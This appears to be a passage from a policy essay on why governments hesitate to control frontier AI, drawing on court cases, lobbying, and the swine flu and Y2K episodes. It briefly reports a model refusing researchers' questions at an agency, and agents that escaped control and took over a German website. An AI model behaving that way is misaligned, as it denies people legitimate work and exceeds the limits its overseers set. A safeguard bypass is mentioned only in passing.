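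The majority also relied on evidence of how Claude and Anthropic had behaved, summarized in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. They held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. The department had also skipped steps the law requires before excluding a company, but the majority treated this as a harmless error. The dissenting judge thought that the 2018 law, like Section 3252, required malicious intent.

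On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). At that point the request was still pending, the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, and the California injunction still blocked the other designation.

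The dispute is an unusual example of state control over a dangerous technology, because the company wanted to keep restrictions that the government wanted to remove. It does show that the government's legal power over an AI developer is strongest when the government is a customer. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic on fairly thin evidence, and Steptoe reports that the majority resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Under the major questions doctrine, by contrast, courts resolve such doubts against the government. But the designation left Anthropic free to train any model and sell it to the public.

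### Is the law really the obstacle?

Some people think the legal limits are mostly an excuse. American presidents can already gain more than 120 powers by declaring a national emergency, according to a count by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute. Presidents also read their powers broadly when they want to. They have used the Defense Production Act for goods as different as missiles and baby formula, and Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". In jhallard's view, the Act's exact wording matters little because a government that cares enough can change the law.

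Much historical evidence supports this objection. Congress barely used its power over steamboats for decades. The Defense Production Act's first lapse covered the entire 1991 Gulf War, but President George H. W. Bush relied on older statutes to give military orders priority.

In the steel mill, eviction ban and tobacco cases, by contrast, courts ruled against the executive, and they have continued to do so. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs, although only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Later that year a D.C. Circuit panel threw out an Energy Department order requiring a retiring coal plant to stay open. A group of states has asked the full court to reconsider (Lotshaw 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*).

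These defeats often came late, however. The eviction ban had lasted most of a year when the Court ended it, and some of the tariffs had been in force for about as long. A president who ordered a laboratory to stop a training run might likewise get months of compliance before a court ruled the order unlawful. He could not count on it, since the company would within days ask a judge to suspend the order, and the steel owners won their first ruling in about three weeks. Weak legal authority probably discourages an unsure president, whose lawyers will tell him he is likely to lose, more than it stops a determined one. A clear power granted in advance removes that hesitation, as the Radio Act of 1912 did for President Wilson in 1917.

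Another version of the objection is that governments lack expertise rather than legal power. In a thought experiment, jhallard imagines the government forcing a laboratory to remove a model's refusals. The laboratory complies, but its staff work more slowly, important researchers leave and investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals. It is plausible that a laboratory depends on a few people who can easily go elsewhere, but the scenario mainly applies to a government that wants the laboratory to keep producing excellent models. Shutting down a training run takes no special talent, though officials would still need enough expertise to judge which run to shut down, and at present they depend largely on the companies' cooperation for that knowledge.

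### China's early rules on generative AI

China's executive faces far fewer legal limits, and it quickly regulated AI that generates text and images. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT. The final version came out in July and took effect on August 15. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company had to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The first large group of Chinese chatbots opened to the public at the end of August, after the government approved them.

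This was anticipatory control, and it met all four requirements for lawful control. The regulator could rely on existing cybersecurity and data laws, it already supervised internet companies, public release triggered the controls, and companies had little hope of overturning the regulator's decisions in court.

The rules mainly addressed what chatbots might tell people, though. They required content to reflect "core socialist values" and exempted models that a company developed but did not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model without breaking them. The final version was also milder than the draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The Cairo Review suggests one reason for restraint. The Chinese government can compel its AI companies more easily than the American government can, but heavy-handed control could drive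 away the engineers it needs.

Legal freedom doesn't reliably produce early action either. In 2008 Chinese dairy suppliers were adding the industrial chemical melamine to milk, which made about 300,000 children ill and killed at least six. The government already had ample power to impose stricter food controls, but it didn't pass a comprehensive food safety law until 2009. The European Union works under much tighter legal limits than China, yet it proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Chinese government's long-standing determination to control public information probably contributed at least as much to its speed in 2023 as the weakness of the country's courts did.

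## Third explanation: industry resists control, and sometimes asks for it

Officials with the legal power to control a technology may still choose not to, because the companies that would bear the cost talk them out of it. A few companies with a lot to lose organize more easily than a large public with a little to gain. The companies also have other advantages over a government, which tend to last until a disaster. But this only partly explains the events of 2026, because AI companies lobbied for control that year as well as against it.

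### Five companies and 300 million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained the imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $50 each. The rule may well fail, even though it would save $15 billion at a cost of $5 billion and leave the country $10 billion better off.

Suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign cuts the rule's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. This is worth 5 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million, to each company, so any one of the five would pay for the whole campaign alone. An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $750 million to the public. It would cost each person about 3 cents and bring an expected gain of $2.50. But one person's 3 cents makes no noticeable difference, and people who don't pay also get the savings if the rule passes. Most people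 therefore leave it to others, and few learn that the rule exists.

A disaster changes this because the harm falls on particular people. If the same $15 billion loss falls on 15,000 families, each loses $1 million and has a strong reason to organize. Legislators also find it harder to side with the companies once voters are watching. Medicine makers, for example, resisted a stronger US drug law from 1933 until the poisonous "elixir" of 1937.

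Industries sometimes lose these fights, which Olson's argument alone does not explain. Congress passed strict laws on car safety in 1966 and air pollution in 1970, although both imposed large costs on a few industries for the benefit of nearly everyone. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics" in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Somebody has to make the public angry enough to outweigh the lobbying, usually with the help of a crisis or scandal. For car safety, it helped that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate its critic Ralph Nader.

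### Investment, information and foreign rivals

Companies also have influence even without lobbying. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on private firms for jobs and investment, so officials worry about driving investors away even when nobody has threatened to leave. A disaster weakens this advantage because investment also depends on customers' trust. When European countries banned American pork in the 1880s over fears of disease, large meatpackers wanted federal inspection to win back their buyers.

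Companies also usually know more about their products than the government does. Steamboat owners refused to help the Treasury's investigators in 1830, and it took years of experiments to find out why boilers exploded. In 2026, OpenAI officials knew for weeks that the company's AI agents had taken over a German website before the public found out, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A disaster reduces this advantage because investigators can demand documents, victims can sue, and employees may be more willing to talk, but the company's engineers will still understand the system best.

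A company can also warn that control at home will let a rival country move ahead. Officials find this hard to check, since they don't know exactly how advanced the rival is or whether it would slow down too. The warning is less persuasive just after a product has killed people at home, and the same accident may frighten the rival's government. It is more persuasive if the disaster is a foreign attack. A state may then take control of a technology to develop it faster, as states do in war.

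### California's frontier AI bill

In 2024, California nearly imposed controls on frontier AI before a crisis. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

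The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards by a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. The objection was reasonable, since a small model in a hospital may do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. But Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which is the kind of dependence Lindblom described.

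A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In this case, industry resistance seems to have delayed control by a year and reduced it to disclosure.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

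The presidential order on frontier models went through a similar process in a few weeks. It began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it, according to AP's *Trump Calls off Plans to Sign Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

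Some officials had compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The draft they produced in May was much weaker. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The draft stated that this part of the order did not authorize compulsory licensing. The Daily Beast reported that a senior White House official had told Politico that the companies had all agreed to the review.

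On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Officials had already shown the plan to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump. Sacks told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter window, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which relays the Washington Post's reporting. That night he began raising objections, and on Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the White House staff. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

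Other people's part in the cancellation is less certain. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also called to object. According to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*, Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, so Musk and Zuckerberg may have done so before or after he decided. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

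Sacks and the other critics argued that companies would not dare to release a model without clearance, so a voluntary review would work like a compulsory one. Sacks also warned that reviews could hold up minor updates, that a later president could apply the system more harshly, and that delays would help China. Officials replied that the order did not cover minor updates and would not bind a later president. The officials were right on the second point, because a later president could write a harsher order whether or not Trump signed this one.

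The critics still had reason to worry about delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that participating companies would release their models later than others. They also questioned whether the government had enough staff for the reviews, since companies had recently released six models in three months.

Trump signed an order without a ceremony on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled one, Fortune (2026) reported. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), is almost the same as the May draft. Review was voluntary in both, but the government's maximum access period fell from 90 days to 30. Some companies had wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only one other notable difference, the addition of the Secretary of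 Commerce to the officials to be consulted.

The objections therefore led to a short delay and cut up to 60 days from a voluntary review. The larger concession, giving up compulsory licensing, was already in the draft before Sacks called. Industry pressure may have led to this concession, but so may the administration's own dislike of regulation.

The industry was not united either. OpenAI supported the order, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Executives can also use their access to ask for restrictions. Later in June, Anthropic took its new model Claude Fable 5 offline after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that the restriction apparently followed concern about a way around the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

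### Election spending in 2026

AI industry money went to both sides of the regulation debate in the midterms. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light national rules that override state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic backs its rival, Public First, which wants stricter rules.

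Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another count, which puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, so its record is less impressive than it looks. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, in a primary there in June. It spent about $8 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. But the winner,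 Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Her loss doesn't prove that AI money backfired. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

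The money doesn't reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. But opponents of regulation need much less support in Congress than its advocates do. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually stop one. Leading the Future's spokesman stressed the 60-vote requirement after the election.

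Public anger can make close ties to the industry awkward for politicians. Three days after the election, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) linked the cancellation to the anti-AI results. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, whose market would shrink if voters kept blocking data centers.

### Companies that ask for rules

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI wanted Congress to require common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports for the most advanced systems. It also asked for evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These proposals went well beyond the June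 order. They followed several incidents in which the company's own agents had got out of control, so industry support for control may itself be partly a reaction to such incidents.

OpenAI's position has changed several times. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but the company opposed SB 1047 the next year. By March 2025, as Axios (2025) observed, the leading AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and competition with China. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reconsidered some state bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. It may have done so for that reason or because voters were turning against the industry.

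OpenAI's support for two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, is weaker evidence of a change of heart. The laws set standards for independent AI auditors and create a public register of them. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, and an audit can help a company limit its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI also announced its support on the day Newsom signed the bills, after the legislature had passed them. Even so, OpenAI went further than the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed both bills because it feared conflicting standards.

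Later in September, AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes. Signing up to voluntary standards is consistent with asking for binding ones, and OpenAI had said that voluntary standards should not replace binding ones. But the meeting gave Congress little reason to act quickly.

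Company employees have also applied pressure, including through a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million. An AI laboratory depends on researchers who may care about more than its profits, whereas Olson's example treats each company as having a single interest.

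### Why a company might want control

The simplest reading is that some companies are sincerely worried. Their executives know what the models can do, and a company that wants to be more careful may fear losing business to rivals unless a law slows everyone down. If so, we should expect these companies to support rules that hurt their own business, including a government power to stop their models, and to keep supporting those rules when public anger fades. OpenAI has called for agreed conditions under which developers should slow or stop work on systems they cannot adequately protect, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI would let the government decide when those conditions apply.

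Companies may instead want one set of rules rather than fifty. OpenAI encourages states to align their laws with common frameworks, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and promised in September to keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. A good test would be whether a company supports a strict national law that leaves states free to go further. A company that mainly wanted uniform rules would probably oppose that law and prefer a weak one that overrode the states.

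A more cynical reading is that large companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford. If compliance costs $100 million a year, that is 0.5 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 20 percent for one with $500 million. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large meatpackers welcomed federal inspection partly for this reason. OpenAI's proposal is evidence against the crudest version of this reading, because it would spare start-ups and small developers. But the rules would apply to a start-up once it built a frontier model, which is also when it would begin to threaten the leading companies. One could distinguish this motive from real concern by checking whether the company supports public help with testing costs for new competitors.

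A rule that companies support for selfish reasons can still be a good one. In 1906 the large meatpackers got Congress to pay for federal meat inspection, and the resulting law probably made meat safer. The motive is more useful for predicting what a company will do once Congress has to choose between particular provisions. OpenAI did not endorse a specific federal bill in September, so it had not yet faced a choice between national rules that override state laws and a stop order that could apply to its own models.

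## Fourth explanation: officials who act early are blamed if the danger does not appear

An official who has the public's attention, a clear legal power and even the industry's consent may still wait, because acting early is risky for him personally. If he imposes controls and no disaster follows, everyone can see what the controls cost and who ordered them, but he will struggle to show that they prevented a disaster, even if they did. According to this explanation, fear of losing public trust and legitimacy in this way keeps governments from acting on forecasts.

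### Who gets the blame

An official who waits escapes notice if there is no danger. If the danger is real, people suffer and voters want someone to blame, but he can often share the blame with his predecessors or say that the experts disagreed. If he acts and the danger isn't real, people can blame his decision for the expense, the inconvenience and any injuries. He gets little credit for acting against a real danger, because a control that works completely looks like a false alarm, and one that works partly leaves people complaining about the harm that got through.

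Suppose ten separate dangers each have a 10 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and each can be prevented for $1 billion. Prevention is worth the money, because each $1 billion spent prevents $5 billion of damage on average. A government that pays for all ten programmes spends $10 billion and typically averts one disaster. Voters see ten expensive programmes and no disasters, so even if they sincerely support prevention, as surveys suggest, they may conclude that this government wastes money.

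However, officials can also expect blame for waiting, especially when someone has warned them in writing. In 1976, fear of such blame was one reason the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

### The swine flu program of 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One soldier died after refusing to go to hospital and joining an overnight hike. On February 12 the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu. Scientists believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected up to 500 recruits, so it was passing from person to person. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. But only 13 men were known to have fallen ill,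 and searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no further spread.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the government's response from files and interviews. When the CDC's outside advisers met on March 10, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 percent, but they did not discuss these figures. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine rather than use it, and nobody answered.

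Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo that called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating all 213 million Americans. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and had to know within two weeks whether to order more. Sencer tied the whole program to this deadline, although only the decision to make the vaccine depended on it. After meeting him on March 15, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year, although private estimates five days earlier had put the chance of widespread swine flu at 2 to 20 percent.

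CDC staff expected people to accuse them of raising a false alarm if no pandemic came, and to be angry about whatever went wrong with the vaccinations if one did. President Gerald Ford's aides told him he was in much the same position. But waiting looked worse to most of them. One health official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews thought no politician could tell voters afterwards that a risk of 2 or 5 percent had been too small to spend money on. One of Ford's aides described Sencer's memo as "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president rejected it.

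On March 24 Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, and that afternoon he announced the program beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who created the two polio vaccines. Within about three weeks, Congress approved the $135 million he had asked for.

The program then ran into trouble that had little to do with the virus. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, and vaccination did not start until October 1. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the public took this demand as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. On October 11 three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained only after the scare had begun that about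 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination.

In late November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in recently vaccinated people. The government suspended the program on December 16. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, about twice the previous record for a flu season, and the pandemic had not come.

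Early figures suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome eleven times as likely. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites a lower estimate of 7.6 times, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. At that rate the program caused some 400 to 450 cases, close to the 450 given in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’*. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, which implies roughly 20 deaths.

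Ford lost the November election, but swine flu had hardly featured in the campaign. His assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, left with the administration. On February 7, 1977, while Sencer and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, were attending a televised meeting about the vaccine, reporters learned that Califano had decided to replace Sencer. Califano's department had told Sencer privately three days earlier. Its reasons included his ten years in the job and his reduced standing after swine flu, but observers assumed that Califano had just made him a scapegoat for the program.

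The CDC lost some of its authority too. When the health department asked Congress in 1978 to pay for a much smaller flu program, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". People still remembered the 1976 program during the swine flu outbreak of 2009, when Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) used it to show how officials can fail either by neglecting their duty or by giving people a treatment they don't need. The memory did not stop the government from running another mass vaccination campaign that year, but by then the new virus was already spreading around the world.

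### Was the decision wrong?

Sencer and Millar argue in defense of the program that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They were defending their own work, but rough arithmetic gives them some support. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some advisers may have had in mind a 2 percent chance of a pandemic and a 2 percent chance that, if one came, it would be as severe as 1918, which makes the combined chance 1 in 2,500. If a pandemic that severe would have killed a million people, the expected loss was 400 lives. Vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100, given what researchers later learned about the syndrome. This comparison generously assumes that the vaccine would have saved everyone, but it also leaves out deaths from milder pandemics. An official could reasonably have chosen to vaccinate while being almost certain that a pandemic that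 severe would not come.

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise the officials for never separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. They would have preferred to manufacture it at once and vaccinate only after a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Sencer's staff had rejected this because air travel could spread the virus faster than clinics could vaccinate, and immunity took another two weeks to develop. It is hard to say who was right on medical grounds, but waiting for a trigger would almost certainly have reduced the blame. No second outbreak occurred, so nobody would have been paralysed by an unnecessary vaccine.

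The episode supports only part of the blame explanation. Officials did suffer for acting early, but they had expected this and acted anyway. They had a recent, specific warning from a respected agency, and several of them had grown up hearing family stories about the 1918 flu pandemic. Forecasts about frontier AI have no comparable past disaster to support them, and the experts disagree more openly, so an official who waits has a better excuse.

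### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared failures in banks, power stations and aircraft when the date changed. PMI's *Reflection on Y2K* puts the US government's own spending on the problem at $8.34 billion and cites an estimate by Gartner, a research firm, of $300 billion worldwide. When January 1, 2000 passed with only minor faults, many people decided they had paid for a hoax.

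The economist John Quiggin (2005) made a more careful version of the charge. He accepted that the work prevented some fairly minor problems but argued that most of the money was wasted. He thought the evidence available by early 1999 already favoured "fix on failure", or repairing faults as they appeared. Computers were by then calculating with dates in 2000 and beyond, and Gartner had suggested that about 30 percent of failures would come before the new year. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that serious incidents did not appear during 1999, even in schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little to prepare. Western governments nevertheless told travellers to avoid Italy and Russia, which also came through largely unharmed.

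The comparison with unprepared countries is weaker than it looks. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that the £1.6 million often quoted for Italy covered only the cost of running its co-ordination effort. An essay in Down To Earth adds that software companies released their corrections worldwide, so people who did nothing to prepare benefited from the work of others. That explains the lack of trouble with ordinary commercial software, but not with programs that a Russian bank or ministry had written for itself. According to *Rankin On Thursday*, at least one country, The Gambia, did have serious trouble.

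Organizations that looked closely at their own systems seem to have concluded that the systems needed fixing. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) states that there was no known case of a major organization cutting back its project as it learned more. This could reflect real faults or just caution. It was difficult to tell which at the time because many organizations had spent heavily and refused to share what they had found, as Anderson complained in *The Millennium Bug* (1999).

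On balance, the Y2K problem was real and important systems needed repair, but much of the spending on less important ones probably achieved little. The technology writer Robert Cringely told The Irish Times' *Y2K* that perhaps half the money was wasted, though he still thought the work had to be done. Nobody knows the true share, so his figure is a guess, but his view fits the evidence better than the claim that Y2K was a hoax or that the repairs averted a disaster.

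Managers had good personal reasons to overspend on the millennium bug. Everybody else was doing the same, and a manager who ignored the bug and lost his company's records would have faced the blame alone. He could not have pleaded ignorance, because the date was fixed and the cause was simple. The quiet new year that followed mainly damaged trust in experts in other fields. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that people who deny climate change or oppose vaccines often cite it as proof that experts are not to be trusted.

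### The case against state ownership

Officials who take control of AI early may also be accused of creating a danger by doing so. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made this argument in June 2026. He opposed both outright nationalization and "soft" nationalization, by which he meant equity stakes and profit-sharing deals.

Thierer sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. If officials decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, he argues, fewer people will try new ones, companies will compete for political favour, and the United States will lose the dynamism that put it ahead of its rivals. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators come to equate the public's interest with the interests of the companies they supervise. Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares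 and routes, in the late 1970s and helped abolish it.

Thierer also worries about freedom of speech. Many people now get information from AI models, so a government with a stake in them could influence what the public reads. He points out that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open, and he fears similar pressure over models' output. He wants AI to remain a "technology of freedom" and would address its problems with taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

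The argument about speech is the more convincing of the two, because in the steel plant case an administration used a stake for political ends. Kahn's experience is weaker evidence against safety controls. Congress abolished the board that set fares but kept federal safety regulation of aircraft, and hardly anyone thinks it should have dropped both. Thierer also objects to licensing and lengthy reviews, but his examples mostly concern officials who controlled prices, competition or broadcasting.

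Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, is more open to public stakes but identifies a conflict of interest, because a government may be an AI company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. If a company is worth $1 trillion and a stop order would cut its value by a fifth, a government with 5 percent of the shares would lose $10 billion by issuing the order, and a government with half would lose $100 billion. Kalash suspects that companies may offer small stakes as "political insurance" against harsher treatment.

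To limit the conflict, he would put the shares in a separate public fund with few or no voting rights, and keep the company fully subject to safety, liability and competition law. This would stop a minister from using the shares to dictate a model's output. The financial interest would remain, since the public would still lose money whenever a regulator acted. A government that is also a major customer has another interest, and may want fewer restrictions on a model than the company does, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

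### The case for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that private ownership may be the wrong model for developing AI. They note that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away. If investors conclude that the companies will never make enough money, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over. Public research laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the computers as they run water and electricity utilities.

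They expect publicly owned models to be more open and to serve users rather than advertisers. Cooperation would also replace the rivalry in which each company trains ever larger models to impress investors. Ending that rivalry matters most for safety, because a laboratory with no rival has less reason to rush. But it would end only among the companies the government took over, and foreign laboratories would keep competing.

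Schneier and Sanders's plan depends on a financial collapse, which makes it easier to justify because the government would be rescuing a failing company rather than seizing a successful one. The government would still face complaints about a bailout. It would also pay researchers on civil service terms, and many of the best would probably leave if private laboratories were still hiring.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to act before a collapse and has proposed that the government own 50 percent of large AI companies. If its shares carried normal voting rights, the government could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders. The public would have far more influence, and receive a far larger share of the profits, than with a 5 percent stake. The government would also have a much stronger financial reason to keep the companies growing, and Thierer's concern about speech would be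 harder to dismiss.

### The price of a false alarm

Owning the companies puts a government's legitimacy at risk even if the danger is real. The government has to justify taking property, it becomes answerable for everything the models do, and citizens may suspect it of using them for propaganda. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the government still owns the companies and may find it awkward to sell them.

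Compulsory testing is much easier to defend. When a model passes, the company has lost some time and money, and few voters will be angry about that. Critics are more likely to complain that the testers were too slow or too friendly with the company. This criticism is most damaging after an accident, when people ask why the government approved the model.

A stop order puts an official in a position closer to Sencer's, because it is a single visible decision and the company will publicize its losses. Normally nobody would learn whether the stopped model was dangerous, but a foreign laboratory might release a similar one without trouble. The official would then look as mistaken as the people who sent travellers away from Italy in 1999.

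An open procedure can reduce the blame. At the televised meeting of February 1977, Califano's advisers debated whether to release a combined vaccine against swine flu and another strain to people at high risk. He took their advice to release it despite the known risk of paralysis, and the Washington Post praised both the decision and how openly he had made it. This was a much smaller decision than Ford's, but it involved the same unpopular vaccine less than two months after the suspension. A government could prepare for a stop order similarly by publishing the test results that would lead it to issue one and the evidence it would need to lift it. An official who then stopped a harmless model could at least show that he had followed a rule written before anyone knew which company it would affect.

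## Fifth explanation: when the harm is uncertain, waiting can be the right choice

A government may also delay because it does not know whether a technology is dangerous. Unlike low attention or fear of blame, this uncertainty can justify the delay as well as explain it. Control costs money and slows useful work, with no benefit if the technology is harmless. If officials will soon know more, and can still act when they do, waiting may be the better policy.

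### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). A government could redirect a new technology cheaply while it has few users and investors, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has spread and become entrenched, and changing it is expensive and slow.

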